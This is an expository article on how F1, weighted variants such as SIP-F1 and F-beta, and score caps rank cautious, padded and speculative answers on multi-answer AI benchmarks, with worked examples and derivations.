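# False-positive penalties in F1 scoring: how weights and score caps rank cautious, partial and speculative answers

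## Scoring answers that can be partly right

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare AI models. On some benchmarks, a question has several correct items, and a model can find some, miss others and add wrong ones, so whoever runs the benchmark needs a rule for scoring partly right answers. One widely used rule is F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the answer that is correct with the share of the correct items that the answer includes. F1 often ranks a complete answer with a wrong item above a shorter answer with no errors, which is a problem when a false statement does more harm than a missing one. Two changes to the formula aim to reverse that order. One counts each wrong item several times, and the other caps the score of every imperfect answer.

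The simplest case is the "select all that apply" question, where the model picks from a set of options. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,604 such questions from six fields, including law, biomedicine and the labelling of toxic posts, where a single post can be both a threat and hate speech. For other questions, the model must list entities without being given options. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 prompts for models that search the web, and many of the answers are lists. For one prompt, the model must find every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to the World Bank's 2023 data.

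*Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) treats a research answer as a list of claims, each supported by smaller claims, and gives a claim no credit if it is wrong or if all its supporting claims are wrong. Unlike a select-all question, which has a fixed set of options, an open list of claims doesn't limit how many wrong items a model can add, so the model also has to judge when to stop.

### One question, five answers

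*SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question with six options, A to F, of which A and B are correct, and names the typical ways of answering it. The perfect answer is {A, B}. A conservative answer, {A}, has one correct item and nothing else. An aggressive answer, {A, B, C}, has both correct items and one wrong one, and a gambling answer, {A, B, C, D}, has both correct items and two wrong ones. The answer {C, D} is all wrong.

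Three counts describe an answer that can be partly right: the correct items it includes (true positives, TP), the wrong items it includes (false positives, FP) and the correct items it leaves out (false negatives, FN). Precision is the share of included items that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of all correct items that the answer includes, TP / (TP + FN).

Exact match (EM) is the simplest scoring rule: 1 if the answer set equals the correct set, otherwise 0. Standard partial credit (SPC), which Xiao and colleagues base on ordinary school marking, is the share of correct items given, but it falls to 0 as soon as the answer includes a wrong item. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

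F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays near the smaller of the two, so an answer with very low precision scores low even at perfect recall. For instance, with precision of 0.1 and recall of 1, F1 is 0.18.

| Answer | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | EM | SPC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
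| Perfect {A, B} | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conservative {A} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Aggressive {A, B, C} | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Gambling {A, B, C, D} | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| All wrong {C, D} | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F1 comes from information retrieval, the study of how to search collections of documents. Van Rijsbergen's chapter *Evaluation* (1979) defines a measure of mismatch, E. In its equal-weight version, E is the number of documents that are relevant or retrieved but not both, divided by the number relevant plus the number retrieved. F1 is 1 − E. The name "F-measure" dates from a 1992 conference on information extraction. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) repeats an account that the name came from accidental confusion with a different function F in van Rijsbergen's book.

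### Why the padded answer wins under F1

The aggressive answer scores 0.80 and the conservative one 0.667. The gambling answer, half of which is wrong, ties with the conservative one. Although FP and FN carry the same weight in the formula, leaving out a correct item lowers the score more than adding a wrong one, because it lowers TP as well as raising FN.

The perfect answer scores 4/4. Adding C, which is wrong, raises only FP, to 1, and lowers the score to 4/5. Dropping B from the perfect answer raises FN to 1 and cuts TP from 2 to 1, which halves the numerator and lowers the score to 2/3. Adding two wrong items lowers the score by the same amount, to 4/6.

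The same holds for any number of correct items, N. A complete answer with one wrong item added scores 2N / (2N + 1), which is 1/(2N + 1) short of perfect. An error-free answer with one item missing falls slightly further short, by 1/(2N − 1). The difference almost disappears on long lists. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a model lists the eight planets and adds Pluto. That answer has an F1 of 0.941, while a list that only omits Neptune scores 0.933. With three correct items, the median in SATA-BENCH, adding a wrong item gives 0.857 and omitting a correct one gives 0.80.

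A complete answer can include many more wrong items and still outscore a cautious one when the cautious answer is far from complete. If the cautious answer gives k of the N correct items and no wrong ones, its F1 is 2k / (N + k). An answer with all N correct items scores higher as long as it has fewer than N(N − k)/k wrong ones. In the running example that limit is 2, so the complete answer with 2 wrong items ties with the cautious one.

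OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many AI models, reran Gupta and colleagues' questions in *DeepSearchQA* (2026). The correct answer to one question was a list of five universities. The model named two of them, Harvard and Yale, with a stated confidence of 55%, which gives an F1 of 0.571. Naming all five plus seven wrong ones would have scored slightly higher, at 0.588.

*MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on artistic intent in film, visual art, stage performance and games, partly with questions that have two to four correct options. On the game questions, the video model LongVU selected too many options, with a recall of 91.65% and an F1 of 67.64%. Claude-4.6-Opus tended to leave out correct options, with a recall of 55.78% and an F1 of 59.59%. Yet Claude found the exact set on 18.36% of these questions and LongVU on 1.72%. Ticking all six options on a question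 with three correct ones gives an F1 of 66.7%, so LongVU's lead over Claude in F1 is weak evidence that it could tell right options from wrong ones.

Whether this order is a fault depends on what the answer is for. Someone who wants an exhaustive list may have less trouble deleting a wrong entry than finding a missing one. Gupta and colleagues want exhaustive lists and chose F1 as their main ranking measure, but they report complete answers with extra items separately and class them as hedging. They allow no hedging on questions with a single correct answer, so "Brazil and Italy" as the winner of the 1994 World Cup counts as a failure, although the F1 formula alone would score it 0.667.

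### What exact match and partial credit lose

Exact match removes the advantage of padding, but it scores a near miss the same as complete ignorance. In the running example, the conservative, aggressive, gambling and all-wrong answers all get 0. OpenRouter grades this way, and the answer with two of the five universities scored 0, as five wrong names would have.

Exact-match scoring can discard a lot of information about partly right answers. Of the 27 models that Xu and colleagues tested, 24 had a precision above 80%, but the best exact-match score, from OpenAI's o3, was 41.77%. Llama 3.1 70B is the clearest case. It had nearly 90% precision but 17.94% exact match, and on average it selected about one option too few per question. Much of its low exact-match score comes from these omissions, so that score alone understates what the model knows.

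In *INS-ActBench* (2026), a benchmark of actuarial skills, every model scored higher on the case questions when answers that selected only some of the correct options received half credit. The size of the increase suggests that omitting correct options was the more common error on these questions.

SPC recovers some of this by giving the conservative answer 0.5 and the aggressive one 0, the order a cautious examiner would want. Xiao and colleagues see merit in the sudden drop to 0 because it denies credit to lucky guesses mixed with misinformation. But every answer with a wrong item scores 0, so the aggressive answer, which has both correct items, scores the same as {C, D}. On a question with ten correct items, an answer with all ten and one mistake scores 0, while an answer with a single correct item scores 0.1. On long open lists, where it is easy to include a wrong entry, SPC could withhold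 much of the partial credit it was meant to give.

### From one answer to a ranking

The scores so far have been for single answers. A benchmark also averages scores over questions and ranks models by that average, and each step can change the conclusions.

Gupta and colleagues compute F1 for each question and then take the mean, so a question with two correct items counts as much as one with twenty. Adding up TP, FP and FN over all questions and computing F1 once would give long lists more weight. Suppose a model gives the conservative answer to the running example and a perfect answer to a question with ten correct items. The mean of the two scores is 0.833, while pooling the counts gives 11 true positives, one false negative and an F1 of 0.957. Christen and colleagues also report a more basic objection to averaging F1: precision and recall are proportions, and their averages are easy to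 interpret, but F1 is not a proportion of anything in particular.

Rankings also depend on the scoring rule. In Gupta and colleagues' results, GPT-5 High Reasoning got 59.41% of questions fully correct and Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 56.56%, a gap within the margins of error. Gemini ranks higher by F1, with 76.86% to GPT-5's 73.24%. Based on the published figures, this is because Gemini had more partly right answers and fewer with nothing right. About 31% of Gemini's answers were neither fully correct nor fully incorrect, compared with 21% of GPT-5's, and the average F1 of those answers was nearly the same, at 0.66 for Gemini and 0.67 for GPT-5.

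Classifiers with the same F1 score can also differ widely in precision and recall. Christen and colleagues show two classifiers that both have an F1 of 0.769, one with precision of 0.942 and recall of 0.650, the other with precision of 0.654 and recall of 0.933. They recommend always reporting precision and recall alongside F1.

Xiao and colleagues at Alibaba instead changed how each answer is scored. In February 2026 they introduced Strict Imperfection Penalty F1 (SIP-F1) for SPM-Bench, a set of 2,703 doctoral-level questions about microscope images, for which a model may have to select several options. A perfect answer still scores 1. For any other answer, SIP-F1 multiplies the number of wrong items by a weight Γ of 6 in the F1 formula, then multiplies the result by a cutoff λ of 0.6.

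## Multiplying wrong items inside F1

The weight Γ changes only the precision term of F1. Xiao and colleagues replace ordinary precision with a weighted version:

weighted precision = TP / (TP + Γ × FP)

Recall remains TP / N, and the score is still the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the aggressive answer {A, B, C}, a false-positive weight of 6 lowers precision from 0.667 to 2 / (2 + 6), or 0.25.

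A shorter formula makes the effect easier to see. The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The reciprocal of weighted precision is (TP + Γ × FP) / TP, and the reciprocal of recall is N / TP. Adding them and dividing 2 by the sum gives:

F1-Γ = 2TP / (TP + Γ × FP + N)

F1-Γ is the score before SIP-F1 applies its cutoff. The cutoff multiplies all imperfect scores by the same factor, so it can't change how imperfect answers rank against each other. The scores below leave out the cutoff unless otherwise noted.

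Because N equals TP + FN, the denominator can also be written as 2TP + Γ × FP + FN. This is the F1 formula with each wrong item counted Γ times, so Γ = 1 gives ordinary F1. With Γ = 6, the answer {A, B, C} scores the same as A and B plus six wrong items would under F1.

An answer with no correct items scores 0 whatever the weight, whether it contains one wrong item or five, so Γ lowers the score only of answers that are at least partly right. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) notes that the harmonic-mean version of F1 is undefined when no items are correct, while the version written in counts still works. The same is true of F1-Γ.

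### The running example at four weights

The question with six options, of which A and B are correct, gives these scores:

| Answer | Γ = 1 | Γ = 2 | Γ = 6 | Γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conservative {A} | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Aggressive {A, B, C} | 0.80 | 0.667 | 0.40 | 0.286 |
| Gambling {A, B, C, D} | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| One right, one wrong {A, C} | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.222 | 0.154 |

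The conservative answer has no wrong items, so its score is the same in every column. The aggressive answer scores higher than the conservative one when Γ is below 2, the same at Γ = 2, and lower when Γ is above 2. At Γ = 6 the answers rank in the order Xiao and colleagues want: perfect, conservative, aggressive, gambling.

The first wrong option brings most of the penalty, so a model that has already included one loses much less by adding a second. At Γ = 6, adding C to the perfect answer lowers the score by 0.60. Adding D as well lowers it by another 0.15, and adding E after that lowers it by 0.07. Completeness still raises the score among answers with errors. The gambling answer and {A, C} are both half wrong, but the gambling answer scores slightly higher because it includes both correct items.

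As Γ grows without limit, the score of every answer with a wrong item approaches 0, while every error-free answer keeps its ordinary F1. This is close to standard partial credit, except that an error-free answer earns its F1 instead of its recall, so the conservative answer gets 0.667 instead of 0.5. Unlike Γ, F-beta, the older way of favouring precision, also changes the scores of error-free answers.

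### How large Γ has to be

Xiao and colleagues claim that, on any question, an answer with a wrong item scores below even the most conservative correct answer. The running example fits this claim, but it has only two correct items.

F1-Γ rises with every correct item and falls with every wrong one, so the highest-scoring answer that contains an error lists all N correct items and one wrong item. A cautious answer that scores higher than this one also scores higher than every other answer that contains an error.

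A cautious answer with k correct items and no wrong ones scores 2k / (k + N). The padded answer scores 2N / (2N + Γ). The cautious answer wins if

2k / (k + N) > 2N / (2N + Γ)

Cross-multiplying gives k(2N + Γ) > N(k + N), which simplifies to kΓ > N(N − k), or

Γ > N(N − k) / k

Under plain F1, the same expression gives the number of wrong items at which a complete answer ties with the cautious one. With the weight, each wrong item counts as Γ wrong items instead of one. The table gives the value that Γ must exceed.

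| Correct items, N | Cautious answer gives 1 | Gives 2 | Gives 3 | Gives 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 | – | – |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 1.33 | – |
| 5 | 20 | 7.5 | 3.33 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 56 | 24 | 13.3 | 8 |

A cautious answer that omits only one item wins whenever Γ is above 2, however many correct items there are. But the claim is about the most conservative answer, which gives a single item. That answer wins only if Γ exceeds N(N − 1), where N is the number of correct items. A weight of 6 is enough when there are two correct items, produces a tie when there are three, and is too low when there are four or more.

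The tie appears in Xiao and colleagues' sensitivity table, which covers questions with one, two and three correct items. When there are three, an answer that gives only one of them and an answer that gives all three plus a wrong item both score 0.300 after the cutoff of 0.6. They tie at all six cutoffs in the table. In their discussion, Xiao and colleagues instead compare the answer with the wrong item to one that gives two of the three correct items, which scores higher, at 0.480.

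They also describe the order as stable for Γ from 4 to 8, based on the example with two correct items. With three correct items, the one-item answer scores 0.50 before the cutoff, while the padded answer scores 0.60 at Γ = 4 and 0.429 at Γ = 8, so the order flips in the middle of that range. With four correct items, the padded answer scores higher across the whole range.

The scores also do not stay in fixed tiers as questions get longer, although Xiao and colleagues say that conservative answers stay near 0.4 and aggressive ones near 0.25 after the cutoff. Before the cutoff, as the number of correct items goes from two to five, the one-item answer's score falls from 0.667 to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.333, while the padded answer's score rises from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.571 and 0.625. The two scores are equal at three correct items, and the padded answer scores higher at four and five.

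SPM-Bench includes questions of this length. Two of the sample questions that Xiao and colleagues print have three correct options. One asks which of six statements fit a set of electron microscope images that show one solid phase giving way to another in a liquid. The correct statements are A, B and D. A model that selects only A scores 0.50, and so does a model that selects all three plus C, which wrongly says the change takes place within the solid.

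### What happens on longer lists

The condition can also be written as the share of correct items that a cautious answer needs in order to beat the padded one:

k / N > N / (N + Γ)

With Γ = 6, the cautious answer must give more than a third of the correct items when there are three, more than half when there are six, and more than two thirds when there are twelve. The same weight therefore protects cautious answers less on long lists.

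Answer lists of four or more items are common. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) presents 9,045 questions whose answers are lists drawn from Wikipedia tables. The shortest lists have three items and the median list has four. If the benchmark used Γ = 6, a single correct item would not outscore the padded answer on any question. At the median length, it would score 0.40 and the padded answer 0.571.

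The benchmark uses ordinary F1, and two of its worked examples show what weighting wrong items would change. Asked which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022, the model names three of the four winners and adds *Wonderlus*, a nominee that did not win, for an F1 of 0.75. Asked for Dua Lipa's nominations for a choreography award, the model gives two of the four and nothing wrong, for an F1 of 0.67.

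With Γ = 6, the film answer drops to 0.462 and the music answer stays at 0.667, so the error-free answer moves ahead. If the model had given only one of the nominations, however, it would have scored 0.40 and stayed behind. The film answer is itself incomplete, so this comparison needs a more general condition. An error-free answer with k correct items beats an answer with t correct and f wrong ones if

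Γ > N(t − k) / (k × f)

The threshold is 4 × (3 − 2) / (2 × 1), or 2, for the film and music answers, and it would be 8 for a single nomination.

Even within one benchmark, the effect of a fixed weight can vary by subject. In the select-all questions that Xu and colleagues collected, the median number of correct options is five in law and biomedicine and two in the other four fields. With Γ = 6 and two correct options, a single correct choice scores higher than the padded answer. With five correct options, two correct choices score only 0.571 against the padded answer's 0.625, so a model needs three to score higher.

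Xu and colleagues also found that models leave out more options as the number of correct ones grows. Short, incomplete answers are therefore probably most common on the questions where Γ = 6 does least to rank them above padded ones.

Whether that is a defect depends on how bad a wrong item is. For the list of eight planets plus Pluto from Gupta and colleagues, a weight of 6 lowers the score from 0.941 to 0.727. A list with no mistakes would need at least five planets to beat that, since five would score 0.769 and four would score 0.667. Mars alone would score 0.222. Few people would prefer that to the full list with Pluto, so on long lists the formula's ranking is arguably better than the one claimed for it. A laboratory that acts on every item may disagree, since one false identification can waste an experiment.

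No fixed weight makes the claim true for lists of every length. For lists of ten, Γ would have to exceed 90. At that weight, the aggressive answer in the running example would score about 0.04, and the rule would hardly differ from giving 0 for any mistake.

A high weight also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Suppose a question has four correct items but the key lists only three. A model that gives all four appears to have three right and one wrong. Its unweighted F1 is 0.857, but with Γ = 6 it scores 0.50, the same as a model that names only one of the three items in the key. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had a second person check every draft question, and these checkers flagged 532 drafts for missing items. After corrections, an audit of 481 questions found errors of any kind in 8, mostly from ambiguous wording.

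### Selecting every option

Ticking every box is the extreme form of padding on a select-all question. Under plain F1, it is the best policy for a model that has no information about which items are correct. Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier that gives every example the same probability of being positive maximises its expected F1 by labelling them all positive.

The same reasoning applies to the options of a single question. If a model picks c options at random, the F1 denominator is c + N whether the picks are right or wrong. The expected number of correct picks is proportional to c, while the denominator grows proportionally more slowly because N is fixed, so each extra pick raises the expected score. With two correct options out of six, one random pick scores 0.222 on average and selecting all six scores 0.50.

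Lipton and colleagues considered a system that tags medical articles with a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. If the system lost the features it needed to recognise a rare term, it would have to assign that term frequently to maximise F1 averaged over terms, which they call far from desirable.

With Γ above 1, a wrong pick adds more to the denominator than a right one. Xiao and colleagues say that a model that lists all options will see its score approach zero, and that at Γ = 6 it scores below a purely random guess. On a question with six options, selecting everything gives N correct items and 6 − N wrong ones, so the score is

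2N / (2N + Γ(6 − N))

The table compares this with an answer that gives one correct option and with blind guessing. The last column shows the highest average score from picking a fixed number of options at random, with that number in brackets.

| Correct options, N | Select all, Γ = 1 | Select all, Γ = 6 | One correct option | Best blind guess, Γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.143 | 0.667 | 0.222 (pick 1) |
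| 3 | 0.667 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.280 (pick 2) |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.402 (pick 4) |
| 5 | 0.909 | 0.625 | 0.333 | 0.625 (pick 6) |

When two options are correct, the weight works as intended. Selecting everything earns about a fifth of what giving one correct option earns, and less on average than a single random pick. With three correct options, selecting everything is still a poor choice. With four, it scores the same as giving one correct option and almost as much as the best blind guess. With five, it scores nearly twice as much as giving one correct option, and a model guessing blindly can do no better than selecting everything, as under F1.

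The penalty weakens as the number of correct options rises, because fewer wrong options are left to select. With two correct options, ticking every box adds four wrong items, which count as 24 in the denominator. With five, it adds only one wrong item, which counts as 6, and also selects five correct ones.

The score for selecting every option depends on the proportion of options that are correct. With Γ = 6, it is 0.143 for two correct options out of six and also for five out of fifteen. Xu and colleagues aimed for two to three options per correct answer in their questions, and at those ratios selecting everything would score between 0.143 and 0.25. A benchmark designer can therefore discourage selecting everything by adding wrong options, without raising Γ. Adding options doesn't lower the score of the padded answer, though, because it contains only one wrong item however many are available.

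An open list has no fixed set of options to exhaust, but a model can still keep adding guesses. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran instruct models to list up to ten items. If a question has four correct items and a model lists all four plus six wrong ones, its F1 is 0.571. With Γ = 6, its score would be 0.182, well below the 0.40 for a single correct item. At the same weight, a model that listed all four correct items and only one wrong item would score 0.571.

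## Precision-weighted F-beta and how it relates to Γ

F-beta, the older way of favouring precision, has a setting, β, that equals 1 in ordinary F1. Values below 1 favour precision, and values above 1 favour recall:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + FP + β²FN)

F-beta's denominator counts a wrong item as 1 and an omitted item as β². F0.5 sets β = 0.5, so an omission counts a quarter as much as a wrong item. When β = 0, omissions don't count and F-beta equals precision. As β grows, F-beta approaches recall.

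F0.5 already ranks the answers in the running example in the order that Xiao and colleagues want. When the correct options are A and B, the conservative answer {A} scores 1.25/1.5, or 0.833, the aggressive answer {A, B, C} scores 2.5/3.5, or 0.714, and the gambling answer {A, B, C, D} scores 2.5/4.5, or 0.556. Xiao and colleagues compare SIP-F1 with exact match, standard partial credit and ordinary F1, but not with F-beta, so their comparison doesn't show that a new formula was needed to produce this order.

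### One family of scores

F-beta and F1-Γ both belong to a family that gives wrong and omitted items separate weights, a and b:

score = TP / (TP + a × FP + b × FN)

The formula comes from psychology, where *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) proposed it as one model of how people judge whether two things are alike. The model treats each thing as a set of features and compares the features they share with those that only one of them has. Tversky was arguing against theories that treat similarity as a distance, which is the same in both directions. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea, and the model can allow for that difference by giving unequal weights to the two sets of unshared features.

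The formula now called the Tversky index compares two sets, which on a benchmark are the answer and the key. Dividing the numerator and denominator of F-beta by 1 + β², and those of F1-Γ by 2, gives each score's Tversky weights.

| Score | Weight of a wrong item, a | Weight of an omitted item, b | Ratio a/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| F0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| F-beta | 1/(1 + β²) | β²/(1 + β²) | 1/β² |
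| F1-Γ | Γ/2 | 0.5 | Γ |
| F1-Γ with Γ = 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |

Tversky lists the equivalents of F1 and precision among the special cases but gives no reason to prefer any particular weights. The paper's main theorem is about a different model, which subtracts the unshared features instead of dividing by them.

### Why the order depends only on the ratio

Take any answer with at least one correct item, and let r be the ratio a/b, with b above 0. The reciprocal of its score is

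1/score = 1 + (a × FP + b × FN) / TP = 1 + b × (r × FP + FN) / TP

The last fraction, (r × FP + FN) / TP, is the weighted number of errors per correct item. It depends on r but not on a or b separately. Since b is positive, a larger fraction always gives a lower score, and equal fractions give equal scores. Two scores with the same r therefore rank all answers with at least one correct item in the same order. An answer with no correct items scores 0 under both and comes last.

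The ratio of false-positive weight to false-negative weight is 1/β² in F-beta and Γ in F1-Γ, so the two scores rank answers identically when β² = 1/Γ. A Γ of 6 corresponds to a β of about 0.41, and F0.5 corresponds to a Γ of 4. The proof also covers answers to different questions.

Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, cite a general result that multiplying the weights of false positives and false negatives by the same number leaves a ranking of classifiers unchanged.

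F-beta therefore has the same problem with long lists as F1-Γ. When three items are correct, F0.5 gives 0.714 to an answer with only one of them and 0.789 to an answer with all three plus a wrong one. The one-item answer scores higher only if Γ exceeds 6, which means a β below 0.41.

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, explains F-beta in terms of the costs of errors. Suppose each wrong item costs 1 and each omission costs β². F-beta lowers the score by the total cost divided by a quantity that grows with the number of items given. If two systems have the same total cost, the one that gives more items therefore scores higher, which Ferrer calls an odd thing to reward. For example, if there are eight correct items and the metric is F0.5, an answer with four of them and no errors has a cost of 4 × 0.25, or 1. An answer with all eight and one wrong item also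 has a cost of 1. The first scores 0.833 and the second 0.909.

No single β penalizes false positives and missed items equally in all cases. Moore (2021), in *Indirectly Supervised English Sentence Break Prediction Using Paragraph Break Probability Estimates*, worked this out for programs that split text into sentences. For F-beta to depend only on the total number of errors, β² must equal 1 minus the ratio of errors to correct items. With two correct items and one error, β² is 0.5, which is the tie at Γ = 2 in the running example. With ten correct items and one error, it is 0.9.

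In Moore's example, two programs look for 100 sentence breaks and each makes 100 errors. One misses 25 breaks and adds 75 false ones, for an F1 of 0.60. The other misses 75 and adds 25, for an F1 of 0.333. Moore considered false breaks the worse error, because a later program can find a missed break but may be unable to repair a false one. Both programs have a precision of 0.5, so the one with 75 false breaks scores higher at any β above 0 and at any Γ. Moore counted errors per actual sentence break instead of using F-measures.

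### Same order, different averages

A matched pair of F-beta and F1-Γ scores ranks answers in the same order, but the gaps between the answers' scores differ. The table shows two such pairs for the running example.

| Answer | F0.5 | F1-Γ, Γ = 4 | F-beta, β = 0.41 | F1-Γ, Γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conservative {A} | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.875 | 0.667 |
| Aggressive {A, B, C} | 0.714 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
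| Gambling {A, B, C, D} | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.538 | 0.25 |
| One right, one wrong {A, C} | 0.50 | 0.286 | 0.50 | 0.222 |
| All wrong {C, D} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F-beta always lies between precision and recall, so the aggressive answer, with a precision of 0.667 and a recall of 1, cannot score below 0.667 at any value of β. Precision-weighted F-beta ranks the conservative answer higher mainly by reducing the penalty for its omission, which raises its score towards 1. F1-Γ keeps the penalty for omissions unchanged and raises the penalty for wrong items. In the shared formula, the weight of a wrong item is at most 1 in F-beta, while in F1-Γ it is Γ/2 and has no upper limit.

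These gaps can change which model ranks higher when a benchmark averages scores over questions. Suppose two models answer two questions, and the correct answers to each question are A and B. The first model gives the conservative answer both times, while the second gives one perfect answer and one aggressive answer. With Γ = 6, the second model has the higher average F1-Γ, 0.70 to 0.667, but with the matching F-beta the first model is ahead, 0.875 to 0.85.

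Although F-beta gives the aggressive answer a much higher score than F1-Γ does, it favours caution more here. Compared with a perfect answer, the aggressive answer loses 0.30 under F-beta and the conservative one loses 0.125, a ratio of 2.4. Under F1-Γ, the losses are 0.60 and 0.333, a ratio of 1.8.

The two metrics can also differ in the other direction. A model that answers {A, C} twice averages 0.50 under F-beta and 0.222 under F1-Γ. A model that answers {A} once and {C, D} once averages 0.438 under F-beta and 0.333 under F1-Γ. F-beta ranks the model with a wrong item in both answers above the model with wrong items in only one, because a half-right answer scores so much higher under F-beta than an all-wrong one.

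If the benchmark adds up TP, FP and FN over all questions and computes one score per model, matched versions of F-beta and F1-Γ rank the models identically, because the proof applies to totals as well as to single answers. The choice between the formulas affects rankings only when the benchmark averages scores, as Xiao and colleagues do.

### How grammar correction came to use F0.5

The best-known use of F0.5 is in grammatical error correction, where researchers compare a program's proposed edits to a text with edits made by people. A 2013 competition in the field scored programs by F1. The next competition, described in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Ng, Wu and colleagues, 2014), switched to F0.5 because users will accept a grammar checker only if its corrections are highly accurate, so missing an error is less bad than proposing a wrong correction. Ng and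 colleagues based this reasoning on a judgement about users and didn't derive the value 0.5 from data.

"The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction" describes F0.5 as emphasising precision twice as much as recall. Because β is squared in the formula, a wrong edit actually counts four times as much as a missed one. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence needs three edits and a program makes only one of them. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3, which gives an F0.5 of 0.714, compared with an F1 of 0.50. The task adds up the counts over all test sentences before computing the score, so F1-Γ with Γ = 4 would have ranked the programs in the same order.

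A year later, *Human Evaluation of Grammatical Error Correction Systems* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and Gillian, 2015) tested the competition's ranking against human judgement. Eight native English speakers with backgrounds in linguistics ranked corrections by 12 of the competing programs, along with the unedited text. The judges received no definition of "better" and no reference corrections. The table shows six of the programs, named by the institution that built them.

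| Program | Precision | Recall | Rank by F0.5 | Rank by judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.397 | 0.301 | 1 | 3 |
| Columbia and Illinois | 0.417 | 0.248 | 2 | 4 |
| Adam Mickiewicz | 0.416 | 0.214 | 3 | 1 |
| National Tsing Hua | 0.350 | 0.188 | 5 | 12 |
| Romanian Academy | 0.331 | 0.149 | 6 | 2 |
| Franche-Comté | 0.700 | 0.017 | 10 | 6 |

Grundkiewicz and colleagues concluded that the parameters in common use may not be optimal, but the published precision and recall figures show that a different β could only partly bring the ranking into line with the judges'. The Adam Mickiewicz program, the judges' favourite, overtakes Cambridge once β falls below about 0.29, but no β can put it above the Columbia and Illinois program, which has both higher precision and higher recall. The Romanian Academy program, second among the judges, has lower precision and recall than all five programs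 above it in the official ranking, so no β or Γ can move it ahead of them.

A β below about 0.13 is too low, because it puts the Franche-Comté program first even though the program makes fewer than 2% of the needed corrections. The judges ranked the program higher than F0.5 does, but only sixth. They preferred its output to the unedited text in 73% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

This is limited evidence about the right β. The judges agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the three researchers had also built the program that came first. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) points out that the programs predate modern neural systems, which limits how far the human ranking applies to scoring today's programs.

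More recent work treats the balance as something users should be able to adjust. Staruch and Graliński (2026), in *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction*, tested three language models on English, German and Ukrainian. They varied the repetition penalty, which controls how likely a model is to reuse words already in its prompt or output. Values below the neutral 1 make reuse more likely, so the model copies more of the original text and makes fewer edits, while values above 1 make it edit more freely.

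For all 27 combinations of model version and language, the setting with the highest F0.5 was below 1. But F0.5 often changed little while the model's behaviour changed a lot. For one fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B on Ukrainian text, lowering the setting from 1 to 0.95 raised precision from 74.2% to 79.9% and cut recall from 41.9% to 37.3%. F0.5 rose only from 64.3 to 65.0, while F1 would have fallen from about 54 to 51.

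Staruch and Graliński do not optimise for a single β, because different users need different balances of precision and recall. A language learner may pick up a mistake from a wrong correction, so a tool for learners should make fewer and safer edits. A native speaker proofreading a book wants to catch as many errors as possible. The main benchmarks in the field still report F0.5 regardless of the user.

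### β as a midpoint between two rankings

In a November 2025 paper, Piérard and colleagues at the University of Liège instead look for the β whose ranking of a set of models lies halfway between the rankings by precision and by recall, which often conflict.

They measure the distance between two rankings by the share of model pairs that the rankings order differently, known as the Kendall distance. If one model has both higher precision and higher recall than another, every F-beta puts it first. If precision and recall disagree about a pair, F-beta sides with precision at low β and with recall at high β. Raising β from 0 therefore turns the precision ranking into the recall ranking one swap at a time, with no detours. Two models with precisions P₁ and P₂ and recalls R₁ and R₂ swap places when

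β² = −(1/P₁ − 1/P₂) / (1/R₁ − 1/R₂)

For the conservative and aggressive answers in the running example, this gives −(1 − 1.5) / (2 − 1), or 0.5, which again corresponds to Γ = 2. Piérard and colleagues find the midpoint by calculating this value for every pair of models, discarding the negative ones and taking the median as β², so that half of the swaps lie on each side.

They first applied the method to theoretical distributions of results. If all possible combinations of true and false positives and negatives are equally likely, F1 is exactly the midpoint between precision and recall in how it ranks results. When the share of positive cases is fixed, as it is when all models are evaluated on the same test, F1 is the midpoint only if that share is about 38%. The F1 ranking matches the precision ranking when positives are very rare, and the recall ranking when nearly all cases are positive.

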